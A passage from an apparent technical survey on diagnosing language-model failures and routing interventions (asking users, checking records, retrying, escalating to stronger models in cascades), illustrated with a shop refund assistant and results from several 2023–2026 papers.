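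A deployed system can't use this labelling procedure directly because it requires the right answer. Simhi and colleagues therefore trained a linear classifier on activations to distinguish correct answers, errors despite knowledge and missing knowledge. Its accuracy was about 50% with the three milder prompts and 60–70% with the harshest, compared with 33% for guessing. The three classes were usually the same size in this test. In deployment, errors despite knowledge would probably be much rarer than correct answers, so a larger share of the answers flagged as such errors would be false alarms.

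The labels are also specific to one model. Even when two models both knew the answers to a set of questions, only 10–36% of the questions that at least one got wrong were missed by both. A team that switched models would have to label its questions again.

### Is the error stable, and was the attempt ever on course?

Zhu, Wang and Shen (2026), in *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation*, diagnose errors with two numbers. They sample $K$ solutions to a mathematics problem and compute the error rate $\alpha$ and the error consistency $\kappa$,

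$$\alpha=\frac{\text{number of wrong solutions}}{K},\qquad \kappa=\frac{\text{number with the most common wrong answer}}{\text{number of wrong solutions}}.$$

They call a problem sporadic if the model's error rate $\alpha$ is below 0.6. At or above that rate, they call it stubborn if $\kappa\ge 0.8$ and inconsistent if $\kappa<0.8$.

Suppose the refund assistant makes ten attempts and six are wrong. If five of the six give the same refusal, $\kappa$ is 0.83 and the error is stubborn. A vote would then favour the refusal by five to four. If no wrong answer appears more than twice, $\kappa$ is at most 0.33, and a vote would choose the right answer by at least four to two, even though a single attempt fails 60% of the time. In general, a vote succeeds when

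$$1-\alpha>\alpha\kappa,$$

that is, when the right answer is more common than the most common wrong one. A stubborn error never meets this condition, because $1-\alpha$ is at most 0.4 and $\alpha\kappa$ is at least 0.48.

Zhu and colleagues use the diagnosis to prepare training data. For a stubborn error, a stronger model writes corrections that address the mistake from several angles. For an inconsistent error, it supplies a structured solution, and for a sporadic one, it changes as little as possible. Two small models trained this way had the highest average accuracy among the methods compared on five mathematics benchmarks. However, the method also selects corrections in a new way, so these results don't show how much the diagnosis itself contributed.

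Computing either number requires the right answer, which the shop doesn't have for a new request. But it could compute both on old requests its staff have graded and find out which kinds of question produce stubborn errors.

A wrong solution may also have been on course until one bad step. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tested for this by returning two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, to intermediate points in their written reasoning on hard mathematics problems. From each point $t$ that they tested, the model finished the solution 8 or 16 times, and they recorded the share $\hat p_t$ that reached the right answer. They then took the highest share at that point or any later one,

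$$V_t^*=\max_{t'\ge t}\hat p_{t'}.$$

If $V_0^*$ is at most 0.1, the problem was out of reach from the start, and the failure counts as a capability gap. If $V_t^*$ stays above 0.1 to the end, the failure is a near miss. Otherwise, the solution became unrecoverable at the first step where $V_t^*$ fell to 0.1 or below.

For example, shares of 0.5, 0.25, 0.625, 0 and 0 at five successive points give values for $V_t^*$ of 0.625, 0.625, 0.625, 0 and 0. The drop to 0.25 doesn't matter because the share then rose to 0.625, but the solution became unrecoverable at the fourth point. A system that detected this could return to the third point and continue from there. Another full attempt could also succeed here or after a near miss, but would probably be wasted on a capability gap. Subhnil and colleagues used 22,877 wrong solutions from the smaller model for training. Of these, 55% were capability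 gaps, 39% became unrecoverable partway through and 5% were near misses.

Finding the type this way takes far more computation than producing the answer, so they tried to read the type from the model's hidden states (its activations). They decided in advance that a probe would count as using information in the hidden states only if its AUROC was at least 0.05 higher than that of the best baseline without hidden states, and the confidence interval for the difference excluded zero. The baselines used features such as the solution's wording and length.

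| What the probe distinguishes | Input | Model | Probe AUROC | Best baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right from wrong answers | Hidden states | 4B | 0.814 | 0.778 | +0.036 |
| Right from wrong answers | Hidden states | 8B | 0.809 | 0.772 | +0.037 |
| Capability gaps from solutions lost partway | Hidden states | 4B | 0.580 | 0.618 | −0.038 |
| Capability gaps from solutions lost partway | Hidden states | 8B | 0.646 | 0.666 | −0.020 |
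| Capability gaps from solutions lost partway | Transcoder | 4B | 0.667 | 0.618 | +0.049 |
| Capability gaps from solutions lost partway | Transcoder | 8B | 0.721 | 0.666 | +0.055 |

Only the last probe met the margin. It used a transcoder, which re-expresses part of a layer's computation as a much longer list of numbers. On the plain hidden states, the same classifier did worse than the best baseline. The difference between +0.055 and +0.049 is too small to mean much, because reordering the data alone changed a baseline's AUROC by about 0.01. Removing problems with doubtful labels raised the two figures to +0.083 and +0.065. The model's internals therefore probably contain some information about the failure type, but an AUROC of 0.72 is modest, and this classifier works only on a finished solution already known to be wrong.

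The probe for right and wrong answers also missed some types of error more often than others. At a threshold of 0.5, it accepted as correct 81% of the 8B model's solutions that became unrecoverable partway and 80% of its capability gaps, but only 47% of its near misses. A router using this threshold would let through most of the solutions that had become unrecoverable.

No single probe located the fatal step better than a rule that used only the solution's length to guess a step about three-quarters of the way through. On the 4B model, a probe trained to find that step came within two steps of it 46.3% of the time, compared with 46.9% for the rule, and did worse than the rule in all ten runs.

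Even locating an error accurately might not help much. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) examined 1,068 failed solutions and found that only 32.9% contained a false equation that its method could locate. In about half of those, the false equation was the first step, so at most 16% of all failures had a correct beginning to preserve. Retrying with the diagnosis recovered 18.5% of the failures, compared with 15.1% for a plain retry.

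### Should the system ask, check or act?

The refund assistant has to decide whether the missing information is in the shop's records or has to come from the customer. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, built a router called PROUR to make this choice. Before each step, it chooses whether to act, ask the user or check the environment, which includes records, policies and read-only tools.

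PROUR first has a model write five independent guesses at what the user wants. For each guess, the model proposes four next actions. The system pools the distinct actions and computes the probability of each one under each guess. Let $p_k$ be the distribution over actions under guess $k$, $\bar p$ the average of the $K$ distributions and $H$ the entropy. Then

$$D=H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}H(p_k),\qquad E=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}H(p_k).$$

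$D$ measures how much the guesses differ about what to do, and $E$ measures how uncertain the next action remains when the goal is fixed. If $D$ exceeds 0.25, the system asks the user. If $D$ is 0.25 or less but $E$ exceeds 0.20, the system checks the environment. Otherwise it acts.

In the refund case, suppose three of the five guesses are that the customer means the newer headphones and two that the customer means the older ones. Under each guess, the model gives a probability of 0.95 to opening the matching order and 0.05 to opening the other. The average distribution is then 0.59 for the newer order and 0.41 for the older. With natural logarithms,

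$$H(\bar p)\approx 0.677,\qquad E\approx 0.199,\qquad D\approx 0.677-0.199=0.478.$$

The system asks the customer which pair they mean. Suppose the customer says the newer one, and all five guesses then assign a probability of 0.6 to refusing the refund and 0.4 to granting it. $D$ falls to zero and $E$ rises to 0.673, so the system checks the return policy. If the policy raises the probability of a refund to 0.97 under every guess, $E$ falls to 0.135 and the system acts.

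PROUR asks before it checks because what the user wants may determine which record to look up. Its weakness is that both measures come from the model's own probabilities. If the assistant were 97% sure of the refusal under every guess, $D$ and $E$ would both be low, and it would refuse without looking for the Christmas notice.

Li and colleagues tested PROUR on τ-bench, in which an agent with access to tools serves a simulated customer. They used 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, and their average weights the two domains equally.

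| System | Retail success | Airline success | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 16.80% | 18.00% | 17.40% |
| May check but not ask | 15.70% | 30.00% | 22.85% |
| May ask but not check | 24.30% | 26.00% | 25.15% |
| Prompted router | 23.50% | 28.00% | 25.75% |
| PROUR | 27.00% | 29.33% | 28.17% |

The two single-intervention systems stand in for always checking and always asking. Neither is strictly a fixed policy, because each acts without intervening when its own measure is low. The prompted router is a language model that chooses directly among the three options.

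The test set is small for differences of this size. In an average run, PROUR completed about five more of the 165 tasks than either the prompted router or the system that could only ask. On the airline tasks, the system that could only check did slightly better than PROUR. The default agent was also a weak 8-billion-parameter model that completed only 17.4% of the tasks by itself. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent, PROUR raised success from 37.12% to 48.20%, but that comparison didn't include the systems with only one option, so it doesn't show that choosing between options still helps a stronger agent. On a newer version of the benchmark, PROUR averaged 29.00%, compared with 26.33% for the prompted router and 26.27% for the system that could only check.

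PROUR routed 240 airline decisions with human-checked labels much more accurately than the prompted router (macro F1 of 0.74 versus 0.54), but its task success rate was only 2.4 percentage points higher. The wording of the questions seems to have mattered more. Li and colleagues trained a small model to write questions that made the user's goal or the correct next action easier to identify. When they replaced it with the same model before this training, PROUR's task success rate fell from 28.17% to 22.51%.

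The method also takes about 30 model calls for each decision. Limiting PROUR to 16 decisions per task reduced the average time from 697 to 559 seconds and gave a success rate of 29.42%, so much of that computation was probably unnecessary. The thresholds also need adjusting for each model. New thresholds for GLM-4-32B raised its success rate from 33.26% to 37.00%.

### When is a request really ambiguous?

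Models that choose an intervention without such a calculation often treat every difficulty as an ambiguous request. In *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025) built a test, ConfuseBench, and largely created its difficulties themselves, so they knew the remedy. If a model failed even with the right documents, they attributed the failure to its limited ability, and the remedy was to reason step by step. If it succeeded with the documents but failed after they removed some, they attributed the failure to the missing documents, and the remedy was to search. If it failed on a vague request but succeeded after a clarification, they attributed the failure to ambiguity, and the remedy was to ask the user.

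Six models, including GPT-4o, identified the source of the difficulty in only 41–55% of the 650 cases. Since 250 of the cases were ambiguous, a program that always asked the user for clarification would have scored 38%. Llama-3-70B behaved much like this program. It recognised 97% of the ambiguous requests, but only 12% of the cases with missing documents and 2% of those beyond its ability. GPT-4o recognised 76%, 19% and 20% of the same three types, respectively. For example, when a user asks for yoga classes in New York and the search returns a page about London, a model may ask whether the user means London, even though the request was clear and the system needed a better search.

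Liu and colleagues improved the choice of intervention by having the model write a follow-up question first. If the question has one factual answer, the system searches for it, and if several answers would be reasonable, it asks the user. A follow-up that merely restates the request suggests that the model hasn't understood it. The method raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 49% to 61%.

Newer models still have trouble separating flawed questions from their own limits. In *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models more than 3,500 questions, some of which were unanswerable because they lacked a necessary detail or had no objective answer. Each model could answer, declare the question flawed or declare it beyond its ability. On questions that depended on knowledge, Gemini 3 Flash had an F1 score of 72.0 out of 100 for recognising flawed questions and 29.0 for recognising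 its own limits. A model that declared every question flawed would get 66.7 on the first measure, so even the 72.0 isn't very impressive.

More reasoning sometimes made models worse at recognising their own limits. On mathematics problems, the version of Qwen3-235B that reasons at length was about as accurate as the ordinary version, but it scored 0.0 on this measure, compared with 84.8 for the ordinary version. Ren and colleagues suggest that models trained to reason learn to expect a solution, so they report a fault in the question when they can't find one. This can't be true of every such model, since GPT-5 mini scored 89.5 on the same measure.

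Agents can also fail to notice an ambiguity. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes five tasks with ambiguous verbs, such as "reconcile", that none of the models flagged, although some happened to choose the safer reading. One model acted too soon in one case and asked an unnecessary question in another, so a higher threshold for asking would have helped in the second case and hurt in the first. ConfuseBench told the models to pick a remedy, while these agents had to raise the problem unprompted, which may explain some of the difference in results.

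An unclear request doesn't always need a question. If a customer asks about returning headphones and both pairs they bought are still within the return period, the answer is yes whichever pair they mean. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, GPT-6-Astra made the correct choice on 92.57% of 4,320 tasks, and 303 of its 321 errors were on tasks where it should have acted. In principle, PROUR's $D$ handles these cases well, because it is zero when every reading of the request leads to the same action. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* also includes requests that are clear but impossible, such as an apartment search in which nothing meets both the budget and the commute. Asking more about the user's preferences can't help there, so the agent has to propose changing a requirement.

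*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) describes an alternative to PROUR that takes less compute. A single prompt asks the model for separate scores for the clarity of the request and its own confidence in the next action. The model rates the request from 0 (fully specified) to 1 (critical details missing) and must ask for clarification at 0.5 or above. The two scores distinguish an unclear request from a clear one that is hard to carry out, which a single confidence score can't do.

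Matsnev tested five models on a shopping task and a simulated household task, after removing details from half of the requests. The method's F1 score for asking at the right time averaged 0.46 on shopping and 0.68 on the household task, about 0.28 higher than with a single confidence score. But always asking would score 0.67 on these requests, so the method did worse than that on shopping and about the same on the household task. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 on the household task cut GPT-5.1's F1 from 0.64 to 0.07 but improved DeepSeek-v3.2-exp's from 0.72 to 0.88.

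Across all the benchmarks, including some without unclear requests, mean task success fell from 28.6% with the single score to 27.0% with the two scores. Matsnev calls this "capability dilution" and attributes it to the model reasoning about whether the request is clear instead of about the task. Each combination of model, method and benchmark had 100 tasks, so part of such a small difference could also be chance.

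Even a well-chosen question helps only if the reply changes what the model does. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) reports that models can acknowledge a clarification and still keep an earlier assumption, most visibly in coding, where the assumption has already shaped the program. *Lost with a Map* (2026) studied a related error, in which a model repeats a value that the user has since replaced. Hiding the old value repaired 17 of 28 such errors (61%) in one model and 47 of 121 (39%) in another, while hiding unrelated text repaired only 7–11%. So once the customer has said which headphones they mean, the shop may get better results by removing the other order from the conversation than by just adding the customer's reply.

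### Are the categories exclusive, and can a system predict them?

One request can need two interventions, as when the refund assistant lacks both the Christmas notice and the information to identify which headphones the customer means. PROUR can deal with this because it chooses again at every step, unlike a system that assigns one label and intervenes once.

The boundaries also depend on how they are measured. Subhnil and colleagues labelled some solutions twice, using a different number of continuations each time. Of the 815 solutions they first labelled as lost partway, they classed 76 as capability gaps and eight as near misses the second time. A capability gap here means only that the model almost never reached the right answer in the attempts it was given, and more attempts might have produced a success.

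Many of these labels record which repair worked. In ConfuseBench, for instance, a request counts as ambiguous if a clarification led to the right answer. The label is therefore relevant to choosing an intervention, but nobody can assign it until the system has tried the repair and somebody has graded the result. A router needs to predict the label from information available before the repair.

*Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable* (Islah, Abbes and colleagues, 2026) tested such a prediction on 1,423 problems that small reasoning models had failed at least once. Besides retrying, the interventions made the sampling more random at one point in the solution, or mixed the model's token probabilities with those of the model it had been trained from. Retrying was enough for 43% of the problems, another intervention was clearly better for 37%, and none of the interventions worked for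 the remaining 20%.

Patterns in the token probabilities of the failed attempts sorted the problems into groups that responded differently to retrying, which rescued 65% of the problems in one group and 40% in another. For an individual problem, though, Islah and colleagues could not predict the best intervention any better than a baseline. Choosing the intervention by group rescued 891 problems, compared with 860 for always retrying and 879 for the best single alternative. This lead would probably shrink on new problems, because each group's intervention was chosen and scored on the same problems. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026), a larger test that fixed the failure labels before anyone looked at the outcomes, likewise found that the labels gave "partial, but not universal" information about which intervention would help.

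A router doesn't need to tell two failure modes apart when they have the same remedy. If the assistant lacks the Christmas notice, the system may decide that the policy is missing or that it is out of date, and it will search for the current policy either way. But if it decides that the request is unclear, it will ask the customer a question, and the answer can't supply the notice.

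## When does passing a question to a stronger model help?

A remedy that suits a predicted mistake may still not be worth applying. It may fail, it may make a correct answer wrong, and it always takes extra time or money. Calling a stronger model is the easiest remedy to analyse, because the system just replaces one answer with another.

Suppose that on a request $x$ the refund assistant is right with probability $p_1(x)$ and a stronger model with probability $p_2(x)$. If an error counts as a loss of 1, keeping the assistant's reply has an expected loss of $1-p_1(x)$. Escalating has an expected loss of $1-p_2(x)+c$, where $c$ is the cost of the call in the same units. If a wrong answer about a refund costs the shop two dollars on average and a call costs four cents, $c$ is 0.02. Escalating is therefore better when

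$$p_2(x)-p_1(x)>c.$$

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, prove that a two-model cascade minimizes expected loss if it passes a question to the second model exactly when that model's probability of being correct exceeds the first model's by more than the penalty for deferring. Mozannar and Sontag's rule for deferring to an expert is the special case in which the penalty is zero.

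Cases in which both models are right add the same amount to both probabilities, so they cancel. What remains of $p_2$ is the probability of a rescue, and what remains of $p_1$ is the probability of a harm. The same reasoning applies to any intervention $a$ that replaces the first answer, so its value is

$$V_a(x)=P(\text{rescue by } a\mid x)-P(\text{harm by } a\mid x)-c_a.$$

The intervention is worthwhile only if this value is positive. A supervisor's reply fits the same formula, with a much higher cost.

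Operators often know how many calls they can afford but not what an error costs them. With a budget of $k$ equally priced calls, the best policy is to escalate the $k$ requests with the largest expected gain (rescue minus harm). *Signed Rescue Routing* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. If a policy escalated one request but not another with a larger expected gain, swapping the two would raise expected accuracy. When calls differ in price, the usual approximation is to rank requests by expected gain per unit of cost.

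This ranking can differ greatly from a ranking by failure risk, as three requests to the shop illustrate.

| Request | Assistant right | Stronger model right | Failure risk | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on the missing Christmas notice | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| Needs a count of days since delivery | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.40 | +0.35 |
| Asks where a parcel is | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.03 | −0.02 |

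If the shop can send only one request to the stronger model, a router that ranks by failure risk will send the first, even though the stronger model doesn't have the notice either. Sending the second request would help seven times as much.

Suppose a small model answers 1,000 questions and gets 400 wrong. A large model would correctly answer 150 of those 400 but get 50 of the other 600 wrong. Both models are right on 550 questions, and both are wrong on 250.

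| Policy | Calls to the large model | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Never escalate | 0 | 600 |
| Always escalate | 1,000 | 700 |
| Escalate every error (perfect error prediction) | 400 | 750 |
| Escalate every rescue (perfect value prediction) | 150 | 750 |

Perfect error prediction leads to as many right answers as perfect value prediction, but 250 of its 400 calls to the stronger model don't correct the error. With a budget of only 150 calls, error prediction wouldn't show which of the 400 errors the stronger model would fix. Choosing 150 of them at random would fix about 56, for a total of 656 right answers, compared with 750 using value prediction.

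A perfect error predictor at least causes no harm, because it never escalates a right answer. A real predictor will escalate some right answers, and these are ones the small model had low confidence in, which the large model may also get wrong. If escalation corrects 120 wrong answers but spoils 40 of the 50 right answers that the large model would get wrong, the total is 680 correct answers, which is worse than always using the large model.

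### When is an error forecast enough?

An error forecast leads to the same choices as a value forecast if both rank the requests in the same order. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that, in this case, escalating the least confident answers is optimal at every budget. The simplest example is a stronger model that is equally likely to be right on every request, because the gain from escalating then depends only on the first model. The order also stays the same if the stronger model's accuracy falls on harder requests, as long as it falls more slowly than the first model's. For example, if the stronger model's accuracy $p_2$ falls from 0.9 to 0.6 while the first model's accuracy $p_1$ falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the gain still rises from 0.1 to 0.4.

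They also identified three situations in which confidence is a poor guide to which requests to pass on, and tested each with image classifiers. In the first, the second model was trained on dogs and only a small share of other images. A rule based on the first model's confidence also sent it pictures of other things that the first model was unsure about, and the second model classified these poorly. In the second, they gave the training images in some classes random labels, so both models did poorly on those classes. When the first model's confidence was low, the system requested a second answer that was no better. The missing Christmas notice has the same effect, since neither model can know about it. In the third, some classes were rare in training but not in testing, and the larger model handled the rare ones better.

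To address this, they trained a small network to predict the gain directly. They ran both models on held-out examples and labelled each case +1 for a rescue, −1 for a harm and 0 for no change. The network learned to predict this label from the first model's output probabilities. Because training minimised squared error, the network's output estimates the average label, which is the probability of a rescue minus that of a harm. At deployment, the system can get this estimate without running the second model.

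The learned rule was more accurate than confidence in all three situations, but there was little to gain when the second model was a good generalist. The rule can also fail when the second model's errors are hard to predict from the first model's output. With a less specialised dog classifier, the network overfitted badly, even though it had only two small hidden layers.

Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, compared cascades of language models with single models at the same budget. For each budget, Bouchard used half of a benchmark's questions to choose the best cascade from a pool of eight models and the other half to test it. The table shows the improvement in accuracy, in percentage points, of cascades with at most two models over the best single model the same budget would buy. Both trained scores use a numerical summary of the question and the response.

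| Benchmark | Best of five untrained confidence scores | Trained to predict errors | Trained to predict gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 3.93 | 2.33 | 2.30 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 6.50 | 5.27 | 7.20 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 2.81 | 2.13 | 3.46 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 8.22 | 6.18 | 7.60 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 7.09 | 4.65 | 7.32 |

Training on gains beat training on errors by 1.3 to 2.7 points on four of the five benchmarks. This supports the theory, but its advantage over plain token probabilities is small and disappears on two benchmarks. The comparison is slightly unfair to the trained scores because the first column takes the best of five results on each benchmark. When the trained scores used only token probabilities as input, the choice of target changed the results by at most 0.6 points.

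Bouchard also derives a formula that explains how a good error forecast can be a poor guide to escalation. Let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ be the accuracies of the two models, and let $A_1$ and $A_2$ be the AUROC of the first model's confidence score for predicting whether each of them is right. Averaged over all escalation rates, the improvement over escalating the same number of requests at random is

$$\pi_1(1-\pi_1)\left(A_1-\tfrac12\right)-\pi_2(1-\pi_2)\left(A_2-\tfrac12\right).$$

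In the example with 1,000 questions, the accuracies are 0.6 and 0.7. Suppose the score has an AUROC of 0.80 for the small model's answers. If it reflects nothing except whether the small model is right, its AUROC for the large model will be about 0.686, because the two models' errors overlap. The improvement is then

$$0.24\times 0.30-0.21\times 0.186\approx 0.033,$$

or 3.3 percentage points. If the score mostly reflects how hard the question is for any model, it might have an AUROC of 0.80 for both. The improvement then falls to $0.072-0.063=0.009$, less than one point, although the score predicts the small model's errors just as well.

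To test this, Bouchard simulated confidence scores that predicted whether each model's answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.90, and chose cascades of up to three models. On MATH, escalating by these scores beat random escalation by 3.9 points when the scores reflected only the model's own correctness. When they reflected shared difficulty as strongly as the simulation allowed, it did 1.1 points worse than random escalation, even though the AUROC was still 0.90.

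### Does a failure forecast identify the procedure worth paying for?

A system can also use more computation on a question without changing the model. In *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk, But Struggle to Predict Which Collaboration Protocol* (2026), Yang, Jiang and colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory ran four procedures on each of 4,181 competition mathematics problems, all using OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. The model answered directly, corrected itself repeatedly, worked as a team of planner, executor and reviewer, or deliberated as a group of agents that shared candidate answers and had to approve one. This design let them calculate what any policy for choosing among the procedures would have achieved.

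After the model answered directly, the researchers showed it only the problem, some descriptive data and the final answer, and asked for the probability that the answer was correct. The model gave a usable number for 4,151 problems. The researchers then tested how well this probability predicted four things.

| Target | Share of problems | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The direct answer is wrong | 43.4% | 0.8847 | 0.8950 |
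| The direct answer is wrong and another procedure succeeds | 36.0% | 0.8544 | 0.7683 |
| The team is the cheapest procedure that succeeds | 8.8% | 0.7259 | 0.1674 |
| Only the group deliberation succeeds | 4.2% | 0.7639 | 0.1041 |

AUPRC fell partly because the targets are rare, since the last two figures are 1.9 and 2.5 times their chance levels and 0.7683 is 2.1 times its own. But AUROC also fell, and an AUPRC of 0.10 means that, averaged across thresholds, about nine in ten of the problems sent to deliberation could have been solved with less computation or could not have been solved at all.

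Low confidence is not enough to choose a procedure, because the outcomes vary too much. In a separate test on 423 held-out problems, the model estimated its chance of success before answering. Among the 104 problems where its estimate was roughly 20–40%, the cheapest procedure that worked was the direct answer for 22.1%, self-correction for 40.4%, the team for 12.5% and deliberation for 11.5%. Nothing worked for the remaining 13.5%.

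Yang, Jiang and colleagues also built a gate from this earlier forecast. The gate kept the direct procedure if the model's confidence was at least 70%, and otherwise had the model correct itself. The next table compares the gate's results on the 423 held-out problems with those of fixed policies and of language models acting as routers.

| Policy | Problems solved | Average tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
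| Always answer directly | 56.3% | 18.2K |
| Confidence gate | 78.0% | 45.0K |
| Always self-correct | 78.5% | 47.6K |
| gpt-oss-120b as router | 73.8% | 71.3K |
| gpt-oss-120b as router, with the costs in its prompt | 78.3% | 88.6K |
| Llama-3.1-70B as router | 80.4% | 155.7K |
| Gemma-3-27B as router | 82.5% | 279.8K |
| Always use the team | 84.9% | 401.9K |
| Always deliberate | 88.9% | 622.1K |
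| Oracle | 92.4% | 101.1K |

The gate looks excellent compared with using gpt-oss-120b as the router, the comparison the paper emphasises. Compared with always self-correcting, the gate used 5.5% fewer tokens but solved two fewer problems. The paper's main table omits that fixed policy, although the figures appear elsewhere.

The gate was also less selective than described. It had no usable confidence score for 94 of the 423 problems, and it sent all of these to self-correction by default. In 72 of these cases the model's output ended before it gave an estimate, and in the other 22 the server rejected the request.

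A better gate of this kind couldn't have gained much accuracy either. Judging from the counts, self-correction fixed 97 wrong answers and spoiled only three correct ones, so even a perfect choice between keeping the first answer and self-correcting would have solved just three more problems than always self-correcting. A gate in that position can still save tokens.

The language models acting as routers used the text and description of the problem to choose among all four procedures. Routers that used more tokens solved more problems, but a random choice would have done about as well. Mixing self-correction and deliberation at random, in proportions that match each router's token use, would solve about 80.5% of problems at Llama's token count and 82.7% at Gemma's. The Llama and Gemma routers solved 80.4% and 82.5%. Yang, Jiang and colleagues also had gpt-oss-120b estimate its chances under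 each procedure, then chose the one with the best balance of estimated success and token use. This is the value rule with the model's own estimates as inputs. It solved about as many problems as the gate but used 52.9K tokens.

The oracle solved more problems than constant deliberation with a sixth of the tokens, which suggests that there is still room for improvement. But this result overstates the possible gain. Each procedure ran once on each problem, and the oracle could pick whichever run happened to succeed, so part of its lead comes from having four attempts and knowing their outcomes.

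The failure forecast is not always this good. On two sets of biology questions, the same model's confidence after answering predicted its own failures with an AUROC of only 0.58 and 0.61. The forecasts of a second model, Gemma-4-31B-it, reached 0.86 and 0.73 on the same sets. Deliberation was the best fixed procedure in nine of ten combinations of model and task. But in the six combinations that the researchers examined in detail, the team solved 2.4–11.1% of the problems on which both procedures that use less compute had failed.

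### How many models should a cascade have?

A cascade pays for the first model on every request and for the second on a share $q$ of them, so its average cost is $c_1+qc_2$. It is cheaper than always using the second model only if

$$q<1-\frac{c_1}{c_2}.$$

If the second model costs ten times as much as the first, the cascade saves money as long as it escalates fewer than 90% of requests. If the second costs twice as much, the limit is 50%. The first model's cost, $c_1$, includes any extra samples the system draws to compute a confidence score.

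Adding a third model creates another chance to stop early, but the operator has to set two thresholds instead of one and pay for three answers whenever a request reaches the last model. Bouchard shows that, at the best settings, the expected gain in accuracy per unit of further cost is the same at every threshold. Suppose another dollar spent on escalating from the first model would yield five more right answers, and another dollar spent on escalating from the second would yield two. The operator should then raise the first threshold and lower the second until the two returns are equal. A search that followed this principle came within 0.12 percentage points of an exhaustive search on new questions.

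In Bouchard's experiments, which covered nine confidence scores and five benchmarks, cascades of up to two models improved on the best affordable single model by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points. Allowing three, four or five models brought no further improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons, and the largest further improvement was 0.43 points. *FrugalGPT*'s headline cascade had three models, but Chen and colleagues didn't compare it with the best pair.

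Overfitting explains part of this result, since a longer cascade offers more combinations that happen to work well on the questions used to choose it. But a third model added at most 0.9 points at any budget even when Bouchard chose and tested the cascades on the same questions, where overfitting can't lower the longer cascade's score.

The quality of the confidence scores seems to matter more. The real scores had an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.80 for the first model's answers. When simulated scores had an AUROC of 0.90 and reflected only each model's own correctness, a third model added between 0.44 and 1.07 points on four of the five benchmarks. Those gains disappeared when the scores also reflected shared difficulty, because the system then escalated many questions that the later models also got wrong. These results come from one pool of models and average over many budgets, so a third model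 might still help an operator with a particular budget.

A system can also avoid paying for several failed attempts by using the question to choose which model to try first. *RouteNLP* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) combines such a router with a cascade of four models, whose prices range from one cent to eight dollars or more per thousand requests. Questions that look hard start with a stronger model, and the system still escalates if the answer is too uncertain. On a benchmark of customer service, finance and legal tasks, the combination kept 97.1% of GPT-4-Turbo's quality at 15.9% of its cost. Without the cascade, the system kept 95.2% at 13.4% of the cost, so escalation corrected some of the router's mistakes at a modest extra cost.

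They also trained the cheaper models on examples that the strongest model generated based on clusters of escalated requests. This cut costs by 21.7%, compared with 9.4% for the same amount of training data without the clustering. If the refund assistant keeps escalating questions about counting days, the shop may do better to teach it to count days than to refine the router.

In an eight-week pilot in a company's customer service division, with about 5,000 requests a day, the system cut costs by 58%, and 91% of its responses were accepted. This is encouraging evidence that a cascade can work outside a benchmark, although some of the accepted responses may have been wrong without anyone noticing.

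### How do errors add up across a cascade?

An operator who wants at most 8% of all requests to receive a wrong answer needs to know how many wrong answers each model can return. Suppose the operator runs three models in sequence and receives 1,000 requests. The first model returns 600 answers, 30 of them wrong. The second returns 300, also with 30 wrong, and the third returns the last 100, with 20 wrong. The models' error rates on the answers they return are 5%, 10% and 20%, but adding these rates does not give the overall error rate, which is 80 out of 1,000, or 8%.

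Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, count each model's errors as a share of all requests instead. Only one model answers each request, so the three contributions of 3%, 3% and 2% add up to the total of 8%. The third model has the highest error rate, probably because it handles the hardest requests, but it contributes the least to the total because it handles few requests.

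The operator can divide the total budget among the models and test each share separately. After fixing the thresholds, Sun and colleagues run the whole cascade on $n$ new requests with known answers and count the $m$ wrong answers that a given model accepts. The model passes if

$$\frac{m+1}{n+1}\le\alpha_k,$$

where $\alpha_k$ is its share of the budget. The added 1 treats the next request as if it were an error, which makes the guarantee valid for small samples. On MMLU, for instance, the first model accepted 81 wrong answers among 318 requests, so its statistic was 82/319, or 25.7%, just inside its budget of 26.3%.

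The budgets were loose. The main results use a total budget of 45%, and the smallest total at which the cascade passed was between 30% and 40%, depending on the benchmark. Actual error rates were lower than the budgets allowed, but the cascade still did worse than always using its middle model. Costs in the table are relative to a simpler cascade on the same benchmark.

| Benchmark | Cascade accuracy | Cascade cost | Middle model accuracy | Middle model cost |
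|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 83.3% | 1.29 | 85.0% | 1.10 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 75.3% | 1.11 | 86.7% | 1.05 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 65.0% | 1.11 | 69.3% | 1.07 |

The prices explain much of this. The middle model cost only 1.67 times as much as the smallest, so a cascade of those two would save money only if it escalated fewer than 40% of requests. The smallest model solved just 54.7% of the GSM8K problems, so the cascade had to escalate many requests or accept many wrong answers, which made the pair a poor choice even with a statistical guarantee.

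The guarantee also excludes some of the answers that users receive. If every model rejects its own answer, the system still returns the most confident one, and an error in it counts as zero. Errors by the replacement policy that takes over when a model fails its test also count as zero. In the experiment, every model rejected its own answer on only three of 900 test requests, but an operator could satisfy a strict budget by accepting almost nothing and returning the rejected answers.

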